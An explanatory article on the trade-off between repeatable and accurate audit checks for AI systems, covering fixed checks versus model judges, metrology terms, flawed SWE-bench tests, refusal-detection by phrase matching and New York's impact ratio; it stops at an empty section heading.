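# Reproducibility versus accuracy in the auditing of AI systems

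## Audit checks, and the difference between a repeatable result and a correct one

An audit of an AI system assesses the system, or the company behind it, against a stated standard. The developer, a hired auditor or a public body may carry it out. Most such audits include an audit check, a procedure that turns a record of what the system did into a verdict or a score. Auditors can write the check as code or a formula, which returns the same verdict on the same record every time. They can also instruct a language model to assess the record. A language model can take account of meaning, which code mostly cannot, but it may return a different verdict if the check is run again. Whether to prefer the repeatable verdict or the one more likely to be right depends on what the result is for. Engineers, statisticians and lawyers often argue about this choice using the same words in different senses.

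The argument matters more now because independent auditors will soon audit the largest developers every year. In July 2026 Illinois followed California and New York in placing safety duties on these companies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual third-party audit as the one duty that the other two states lack. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The audits start on 1 January 2028. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the lead auditor must sign the report. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

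The Illinois auditor examines whether the company wrote a plan for managing catastrophic risks, published it and followed it. Tests of the models themselves are covered as part of what the company committed to in that plan. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and a description of the methodology, but it doesn't specify the kind of check. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* raises the question of who will carry out the audits, since the Act doesn't name a profession either. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is in use plus five years, yet it may forbid the auditor to copy or retain the material behind it. A dispute in 2035 could therefore depend on a report whose underlying evidence was never held by anyone outside the company.

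At the federal level, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have made only a voluntary commitment, in an accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

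The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House on one of the promised controls, which should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A few lines of code can find instances of access in a log, but searching the log can't establish whether the access was unexpected, because that depends on what the user had asked for.

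### The steps of an audit

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and the shop's rule is that this assistant must never promise a refund. An auditor first chooses the standard, here the shop's rule, and turns it into a question about the assistant's replies: did it promise a refund? The auditor then elicits behaviour by sending messages from angry, pleading or muddled customers, and stores the transcripts, which record what the assistant received and what it did. Finally, the auditor applies the audit check to each transcript and reports the verdicts, usually with a rate of violations.

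Some audit problems arise before the check runs. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) audited two simulated human-resources tools, one that drafted performance reviews and one that wrote career statements. A language model turned each tool's written instructions into yes-or-no questions, experts reviewed the questions, and a separate model answered them. The audit left out every conditional instruction, of the form "if the worker is eligible, do X". If X is missing from the output and the stored record doesn't include the worker's eligibility, no checker can determine whether the worker was ineligible or the tool ignored the instruction.

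The shop's auditor can choose among three kinds of check. A fixed check is an audit check written as code or a formula, such as a text match, a unit test (a small program that tests a piece of software) or a ratio. Here it might search for the words "we will refund you". That search would miss "the money will be back in your account by Friday" and would wrongly flag "I can't promise that we will refund you". A model judge is a language model that the auditor instructs to score or compare the audited system's outputs. It can handle both sentences correctly, but its results may vary between runs. A human reviewer can also read the transcripts, but Shergadwala considers the volume of output far too large for manual auditing. People tend to label a sample instead, and auditors use those labels to test the fixed checks and model judges.

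Shergadwala advises using code to check everything it can verify and reserving model judges for questions of meaning. That is sensible, but the refund rule does not fit neatly into either category. Whether a statement is a promise depends on its meaning, yet assistants often make promises in stock phrases that a text search can find with very little computation.

Randomness can enter an audit at two points. The audited assistant may answer the same customer message differently on Monday and on Tuesday, and a model judge may return different verdicts on the same stored transcript. Without stored transcripts, an auditor who repeats the audit and gets a new result cannot tell whether the assistant or the judge changed. Shergadwala warns against this confusion between an application failure and a judge error. Storing the transcripts lets the auditor rerun only the check, on the same assistant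 responses. Replacing the judge with a fixed check, such as a text search, reduces randomness in the checking but does not make the assistant more predictable.

### Determinism, repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

A computation is *bitwise deterministic* if identical inputs always give outputs that are identical down to the last bit. In a *replay*, an auditor runs a recorded check again on the same inputs and expects the same result. Bitwise determinism guarantees that a replay will succeed, but a replay can succeed without it. Suppose the judge writes "Violation: the assistant promises repayment" on one run and "Violation: it says the money will come back" on the next. The bits differ but the verdict is the same, so the replay succeeds if the auditor compares only verdicts.

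The verdicts of Shergadwala's model judges were more than 99% consistent across repeated runs, but the reasons they gave varied. On instructions that called for counting, such as a word limit, the most common justification appeared in as few as about 19% of runs, because the judge cited a different number each time. This makes the judges a very stable instrument for anyone who needs only the pass or fail, but a poor one for anyone who must defend the stated reason.

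We can take the remaining terms from metrology, the science of measurement. Its standard dictionary is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains on behalf of eight international organisations. *Repeatability* is agreement between results when the same party repeats the same check under the same conditions. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* lists these conditions as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. For a model judge, that means one auditor using one version of the model with one set of instructions and settings, preferably within a single afternoon. One measure of poor repeatability is the *flip rate*, the share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge finds a violation in 17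 of 20 runs on a transcript, the flip rate for that transcript is 15%.

*Reproducibility* is agreement when another party, or changed equipment, carries out the check, which is a stricter requirement than repeatability. Two auditors who each write their own list of refund phrases may disagree on a third of the transcripts, even though each auditor's check is perfectly repeatable. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) treats repeatability and reproducibility as two ends of one scale, with results varying least when every influence is held constant and most when the influences change. Many combinations of conditions fall between these ends, so JCGM recommends stating which conditions changed and which did not. Calling an audit result "reproducible" means little until the auditor has said whether the model judge was the same.

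Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* how much a change of judge can matter. They gave different model judges the same pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the smallest judge agreed with the reference labels 46% of the time and the best one 90%. To catch such shifts, an auditor can keep an *anchor set*, a fixed set of cases with trusted human labels, and score it again whenever the judge changes.

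None of these properties makes a verdict correct. *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth, and JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.13 measurement accuracy* distinguishes it from precision, the agreement of results with one another. Random variation reduces accuracy, and so does *bias*, the part of an error that stays the same however often the auditor repeats the check. The absence of bias is called "trueness", a term ISO adopted partly because doctors and lawyers objected to the word "bias". JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.14 measurement trueness* notes that trueness is unrelated to random error. The shop's text search is precise but lacks trueness, because it will miss the sentence about Friday every time it runs.

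The metrologists' terms need some adjustment before they fit an audit. ISO wrote its standard only for results on a continuous scale, so it suits a violation rate better than a single pass-or-fail verdict. Such a verdict is a "nominal property", a category without a size. A draft fourth edition of the dictionary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out for a vote in April 2026, adds a chapter on these properties and uses "examination" to mean determining them. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the useful figures are *sensitivity*, the share of real violations that a check flags, and *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that it clears. Machine-learning papers, including Yang and colleagues', also use "accuracy" for the share of all items that a model gets right, which does not distinguish missed violations from false alarms.

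ISO allows an "accepted reference value" to stand in for the true value, and one permitted source is consensus. In an audit that usually means human labels, and people disagree. Yang and colleagues measured this disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. On one dataset human annotators reached 0.92 and the best model judge 0.75, so the judge had clear room to improve. On another, the humans reached only 0.56 and the best judge 0.62. When reviewers agree that weakly, a checker's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels the auditor chose.

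"Reliability" is the most confusing term in use because its meaning varies so much. To a statistician it means consistency, and to a lawyer it means, roughly, that a court can trust the method. Researchers who study model judges also disagree. Shergadwala uses it to mean low variation between runs, as distinct from performance, while Yang and colleagues include correct judgments, resistance to bias and a complete log. In the statistician's sense, a company could truthfully advertise a refund checker as 99% reliable even if it was wrong about every refund.

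### A worked example

Statisticians have a standard way to put bias and random variation on one scale. Take the estimate that a check produces and split its error into two parts: the distance from this run's estimate to the average over many runs, and the distance from that average to the truth. Square the sum and average over runs. The cross term drops out, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. What remains is

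mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in the original units.

The following numbers are invented. The shop's auditor has stored 1,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain a real violation, so the true rate is 10%. The text search has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99. The model judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and its errors are independent random draws.

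| | Fixed check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations flagged, of 100 | 50 | 90 on average |
| Harmless transcripts flagged, of 900 | 9 | 27 on average |
| Total flagged | 59 | 117 on average |
| Estimated violation rate | 5.9% | 11.7% on average |
| Bias, in percentage points | −4.1 | +1.7 |
| Standard deviation between runs, in points | 0 | 0.6 |
| Typical error, in points | 4.1 | 1.8 |

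The variance in the judge's count is 100 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 9 from the violations plus 900 × 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 26 from the harmless transcripts. The total is 35, so the standard deviation is about 6 transcripts, or 0.6 points. Combining this with the judge's bias of 1.7 points gives a mean squared error of 1.7² + 0.6² ≈ 3.2, and a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 points. The text search has no variance on replay, so its whole error is bias. An opposing expert who reran it would get 59 every time, while the true count is 100. A single run of the judge would have to flag at least 142 transcripts, about four standard deviations above its average, to be further from the true count than the text search.

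A single flag, however, is more likely to be correct if it comes from the text search than from the judge. Of the 59 transcripts that the text search flags, 50 (85%) are real violations, compared with 90 of the 117 that the judge flags (77%). This difference matters if the shop plans to act on each flag, for example by compensating the customer or retraining the model on that conversation, though the text search misses half the violations.

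A real judge's errors are not independent from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues asked the same judge about the same items several times, its errors correlated at 0.66 to 0.71 in one model family and at 0.94 or more in another. A judge that gets a transcript wrong usually gets it wrong again. With a correlation of 0.7 instead of zero, the run-to-run standard deviation in the example would drop from about 6 transcripts to about 3, while the average stayed at 117. The judge would be closer to the text search in repeatability but no more accurate than before.

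The zero in the table also applies only to stored transcripts. If the assistant breaks the rule in 10% of conversations and the auditor generates 1,000 new ones, the number of real violations will vary, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The text search would then return an average of 59, with a standard deviation of 7 or 8.

The text search gives the more accurate estimate when violations are rare. With 10 real violations among the 1,000 transcripts instead of 100, the text search flags about 15, of which 10 are false alarms, and the judge flags about 39, of which 30 are false alarms. The typical error is then 0.5 percentage points for the text search and 2.9 for the judge. With these sensitivities and specificities, the judge is more accurate only when the true rate is above about 6%, and the auditor does not know the true rate beforehand. The auditor can, however, measure each method's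 sensitivity and specificity on labelled cases and correct the estimate for them.

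## Fixed checks that give the same wrong answer every time

The only judgement in a fixed check is in writing the rule. The simplest rules concern form. Suppose the shop's assistant has to send each complaint to the accounts department as a record with an order number, a date and an amount. A schema validator, a short program that compares a record with a template, can confirm that all the fields are present and that the amount is a number. Code can count just as easily, so it can check word limits, which Shergadwala's model judges had trouble with. The other common fixed checks are text matches, unit tests and ratios.

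Fixed checks take almost no effort to rerun, and anyone who disputes a verdict can read the rule and find the line that produced it. For a question such as whether a record contains a date, there is no reason to use anything else. But auditors often ask questions that no rule can answer directly, such as whether a program works or whether a hiring tool is fair. The rule then only approximates the question, and rerunning the check reproduces any bias exactly.

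### Grading software repairs with tests

The history of SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, suggests that unit tests can also have this problem, even though they run the code and observe what it does. Each SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The model receives a fault report, known as an issue, and the code as it stood before the repair. It then writes a change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and must keep passing, which helps ensure that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

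The tests come from the code change that human programmers originally made to fix the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that most of these tests exist to confirm that one particular fix works, not to accept every fix that works. In one of their examples, Django, a toolkit for building websites, crashed when someone submitted a date with an enormous year. The issue as written only requires stopping the crash, but the hidden test requires the code to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

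OpenAI tried to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then quoted scores on this set when they launched models. The research institute Epoch AI also runs the benchmark, and its documentation, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the 500 tasks were flawed.

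That estimate now looks too low. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the tasks. Narrow tests, which require details of one specific solution, affected 35.5% of the 138. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working patch fails if its author chose another name. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check behaviour that the description leaves out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmers fixed all three together. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

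OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it still means about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, even if every task outside the audit is sound.

Narrow tests also favour some systems over others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter. A model trained on the original repair can pass a test that a better programmer would fail, so comparing two models on the same tests doesn't cancel the bias.

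In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) used a rule-based search of the tests to measure the effect of unstated names on another coding benchmark. Parts of the software whose tests needed an unstated name or file path failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts. Removing the affected tests changed the ranking of systems little, but it did change scores within individual projects. The search is itself a fixed check, and it works well because the text alone shows whether a name appears in a description.

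### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 the company audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious after reading the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review, AI agents investigated each task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed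 among the other 445.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of one solution that the task doesn't state | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer from the task | Correct patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests examine only part of the requested behaviour | Incomplete patches pass |
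| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the instructions fail |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from a library catalogue project whose instructions contradicted its hidden test. The instructions asked for a single space and the test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed, and would fail again on every replay.

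This audit bears on the choice between fixed checks and model judges because agents, which can vary from run to run, helped find errors in fixed tests. OpenAI repeated the agents' investigations several times for each task. The agents were more lenient than the engineers, most clearly on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent pipeline in 4.1%.

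Aggarwal and Hu tested whether model judges could identify overspecified tasks. Two models from different companies read each task's description and tests, and a task counted as overspecified only if both judged that some reasonable fix would fail. On 206 tasks with known status, the pair caught 100 of the 112 bad ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 good ones. Rerunning the same check on a separate set of 138 tasks changed 6 flags. A check that varies on about 4% of tasks can therefore expose errors that unit tests repeat in every run. Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro, although the false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown because no Pro tasks are known to be sound.

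The judges might just have been flagging hard tasks, so Aggarwal and Hu looked for correct patches among the failures. They had a model loosen the suspect requirements in the Verified tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, and when the researchers forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The difference supports the flags, but 61% is an upper bound on the share of these patches that the tests had wrongly failed, since a patch may be wrong in a way that the looser test ignores. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so this is not independent confirmation.

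Low-coverage tests produce the opposite error by passing incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the originals. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, almost 20%. In one task, the code must convert any password to text before passing it to a database program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so it passed 25 patches that omitted the conversion. The new tests lowered the leading system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

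But strengthening a test can make it too narrow. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the original solution. They corrected these tests. Even without those tasks, the stronger tests rejected 15% of the patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents write tests that reproduce the fault, accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. The best configuration wrote such tests for only 9% of tasks.

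Wrongly failed and wrongly passed patches partly cancel out in a total score, so a benchmark could report roughly the right percentage while being wrong about many individual patches. Such a benchmark may be acceptable for tracking progress, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular patch is safe to use.

Correcting the scores requires knowing which tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its finding about Pro without the label for each task. Anyone can rerun the tests, but outsiders cannot use OpenAI's labels to rescore a model on only the sound tasks. Some developers are abandoning fixed tests. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent writes tests that adapt to each submitted solution. This should reject fewer unusual but correct solutions, but the tests themselves could become a source of variation.

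### What the projects' maintainers would accept

Passing the tests also doesn't mean a patch is good enough to use. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. The patches covered 95 tasks from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

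Those figures include an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. The researchers also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 35 points. With only 47 patches, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, and the study's error bars don't include that uncertainty.

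The disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. The maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. But when the researchers counted any patch that reached this level as a success, the AI-written patches still scored about half as high as they had on the tests.

Some of the rejections were for poor style or needless length, which unit tests do not measure. Others were for patches that broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Only the second group shows that the tests were wrong about whether a patch repairs the fault, but both groups show that they were wrong if the audit is meant to establish whether a company could use the system's work without further editing.

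In the study, the models had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human programmer would, so the researchers do not claim to have measured the most the models can do. The maintainers worked without the automatic tests that normally accompany a review, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced.

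The researchers also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, they found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task, which supports this assumption. This rate is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, whereas the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and the researchers did not choose them at random. A test that is too narrow can also reject a patch correctly, if the patch is wrong for other reasons.

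### Searching for refusals

Safety audits often need to measure how frequently a model refuses dangerous requests. Early studies commonly searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The search is free and repeatable, but it misclassifies replies that apologise and then give the dangerous instructions, as well as refusals that don't use any phrase on the list.

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) labelled about 7,000 replies by hand according to whether they gave substantial help with the request, whatever their opening words. On the replies held back for testing, keyword matching agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37, while small language models trained on the other labels reached about 0.81. Two ready-made safety classifiers, which are also models, scored 0.39 and 0.36, about the same as keyword matching.

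A later paper, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. Human annotators had labeled 94 of the replies as refusals. The list found 53 of these and missed 41, mostly because the model had declined indirectly, and it wrongly flagged 4 other replies. An auditor relying on the list would report a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of the 47% given by the human labels, making the models look considerably more willing to help with dangerous requests than they were. Running the list again on the same replies would give the same 28.5%.

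The accuracy gap between phrase matching and a model classifier depends on the replies being checked. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both on replies to XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe questions with similar wording. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, and the classifier agreed on 96.3%. A phrase list may be adequate where models refuse in standard language, but an auditor has to label a sample to find out.

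Most large audits now use model judges instead of fixed rules. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) applied two, from different model families, to more than 7 million replies, because fixed rules could not handle partial help or help that follows a safety warning. Model judges also make systematic errors. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that a small model judge had called refusals and found real answers in 136 of them. Small open models are attractive partly because an auditor can keep a copy. Xie and colleagues chose one as their judge partly because companies keep updating their proprietary models, which makes results hard to reproduce.

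### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, builds a fixed check into the law. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. For a tool that selects or rejects applicants, the formula is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

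If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. Anyone with these four numbers who divides the women's rate by the men's will get 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, but a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

The ratio does not measure whether the tool picked the right people. A lottery that advanced 40% of each group would score 1.0, and so would a tool that advanced the most capable men and the least capable women at equal rates. The ratio is also unstable when groups are small. If the tool advances 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.75, but one more woman would raise it to 0.875. Anyone who recalculates the ratio for these 40 applicants will get 0.75, but the next 40 could easily produce a different result.

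For tools that give each applicant a score, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the sample median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top ten, no woman gets an interview. The ratio is calculated correctly, but for a cut-off that this employer doesn't use. The required ratios also leave out age and disability.

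### The same test on a different machine

Unlike a ratio, which depends only on its inputs, the result of a unit test also depends on the computer that runs it. OpenAI notes that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail just because of the operating system or the version of Python. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 Verified tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Typical causes are tests that need internet access and projects incompatible with the supporting software listed for them.

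Other organisations have dropped different numbers of tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so published scores on the same benchmark were not always based on the same tasks. The effect is probably small. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI dropped would change one model's result on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and the difference could not exceed 3.2 points for any model.

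Epoch AI keeps conditions constant by running every task in a container (a packaged copy of an operating system and the software a program needs) and blocking internet access. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, also documents the hardware and computing resources, since these may affect results. An auditor who stores the tests and the patch but not the container may be unable to repeat the verdict, even though the check is unchanged.

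## How much the verdicts of model judges vary

To apply the shop's refund rule with a model judge, an auditor writes a prompt, the text that the judge receives. It contains the transcript, a question about it and instructions for the form of the answer. Shergadwala's judges, for instance, had to write a justification before each yes-or-no answer. Most prompts also include a rubric, a list of criteria for reaching the verdict.

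Other auditors ask the judge for a score. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had judges rate replies from 0 to 100 on criteria such as correctness and clarity, and gave them a description of each 20-point band. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or can sometimes call a tie.

A judge's scores can conflict with its own pairwise choices. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices matched best, agreeing on 78% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, but on only 42% when all six came from one model and were therefore close in quality.

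The auditor also sets the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, though numerical effects in the computers that run it can still change the result.

The verdict on the same transcript may change when the auditor calls the same judge again, reverses the order of two answers, rewords the prompt, or switches to a different judge or a newer version of the same one. Only the repeated call tests repeatability, because the other changes alter the conditions.

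### Calling the same judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two model judges to assess each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's usual one for that pair, averaged 13.6% across both judges. Most pairs were much more stable, with a median flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight pairs per judge exceeded 20%.

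The flip rate reached 56% on the worst pair, a reasoning question, where the most common verdict got only 22 of the 50 votes (1 − 22/50 = 0.56). With two possible verdicts the rate could not exceed 50%, because one of them must get at least half the votes, but Yagubyan's judges could also declare a tie, which raises the maximum to two-thirds.

These figures are probably higher than an auditor would see with a current judge on ordinary material. Yagubyan chose pairs that were hard to separate, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are small models from 2024 and 2025. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the flips come from the order rather than from repeating the call. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

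*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) better isolates the effect of repeating a call. In its test, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs ten times at temperature 0 with identical inputs. The average flip rate was 6.4%. The judge gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs and changed its verdict at least once on the other 10, but the same system won overall in all ten runs. A single run was therefore enough to tell which system was better, but not to defend the verdict on a particular pair.

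The verdicts of later models vary even less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the share of individual verdicts that match the judge's majority verdict, which is 1 minus the average flip rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, this share was 97.9% on MT-Bench, a common set of test questions, and 98.6% on the more difficult JudgeBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 98.9% on both.

If single verdicts are unstable, the auditor can take a majority vote. One vote matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of Yagubyan's cases, and it took 11 votes on average to match it with 95% probability. Three votes were enough for the 14 most stable pairs, but even 50 were not enough for the other 15. Yagubyan describes the minority verdicts as "incorrect", but the study had no human labels for these pairs. An auditor who takes 11 votes can therefore estimate the judge's most frequent verdict, but not whether that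 verdict is correct.

### Reversing the answers and rewording the prompt

A judge's verdicts can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on which answer it reads first. In *Reliability without Validity*, the small open model Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of any judge on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs. Reversing the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. An auditor who reran it with the answers in their original order would have seen almost none of this effect of order. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversal changed only 2–4% of verdicts.

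Judges reverse their verdicts more often on harder pairs. Yang and colleagues used deliberately tricky pairs, on which the smallest judge changed 32.0% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, changed 14.7%. Feng and colleagues found that their most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. These rates include some random variation, because each order of a pair was judged in a separate call.

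People are not obviously more consistent. When Feng and colleagues gave pairs from the same collection to 20 graduate-level students, the two orders produced conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. However, a different student judged each order, so these figures also include ordinary disagreement between people.

Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were changing their criteria from one pair to the next. They had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, which reduced the contradictions by 16%. An auditor can also show every pair in both orders, so that neither answer benefits from its position. A yes-or-no question about a single transcript, such as whether the assistant promised a refund, avoids the problem.

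Taking the majority of repeated verdicts does not remove the effect of wording. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and ran both prompts 20 times per judge on each of 10 questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of those changes may be chance, because two batches of 20 votes can disagree on a nearly tied pair even when the prompt is the same. But an auditor who records the judge's name and not the exact prompt has not recorded enough to repeat the check.

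### Choosing a different judge

Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 pairs, or 76%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two judges each flag 10 of the shop's 100 transcripts. They both flag the same 5 and clear the same 85, so they agree on 90%. If each had flagged a tenth of the transcripts at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For Yagubyan's judges, kappa was 0.51.

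Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, by making agreement look low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On one of Shergadwala's questions, repeated runs agreed 99.8% of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts was only 0.523. When verdicts barely vary, chance agreement is close to 100%, which leaves so little possible agreement above chance that a few differences lower kappa sharply. Shergadwala relied instead on Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.996. Audits often find few violations, so a report that gives kappa should also give the raw agreement.

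Scores usually vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of language models for German public administration. They had GPT-4o Mini score the same material ten times and compared its scores with those of Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. Depending on the criterion, the spread between judges was two to four times the spread between runs of GPT-4o Mini.

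The judges differed partly because they applied different standards. When judging whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score on 90% of samples. It marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, whereas Llama accepted a reasonable inference. Dalerci and colleagues point out that a public authority may well want the stricter reading. If so, the rubric should specify it, because otherwise the choice of judge determines the standard without anyone noticing.

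### An audit of twelve essay graders

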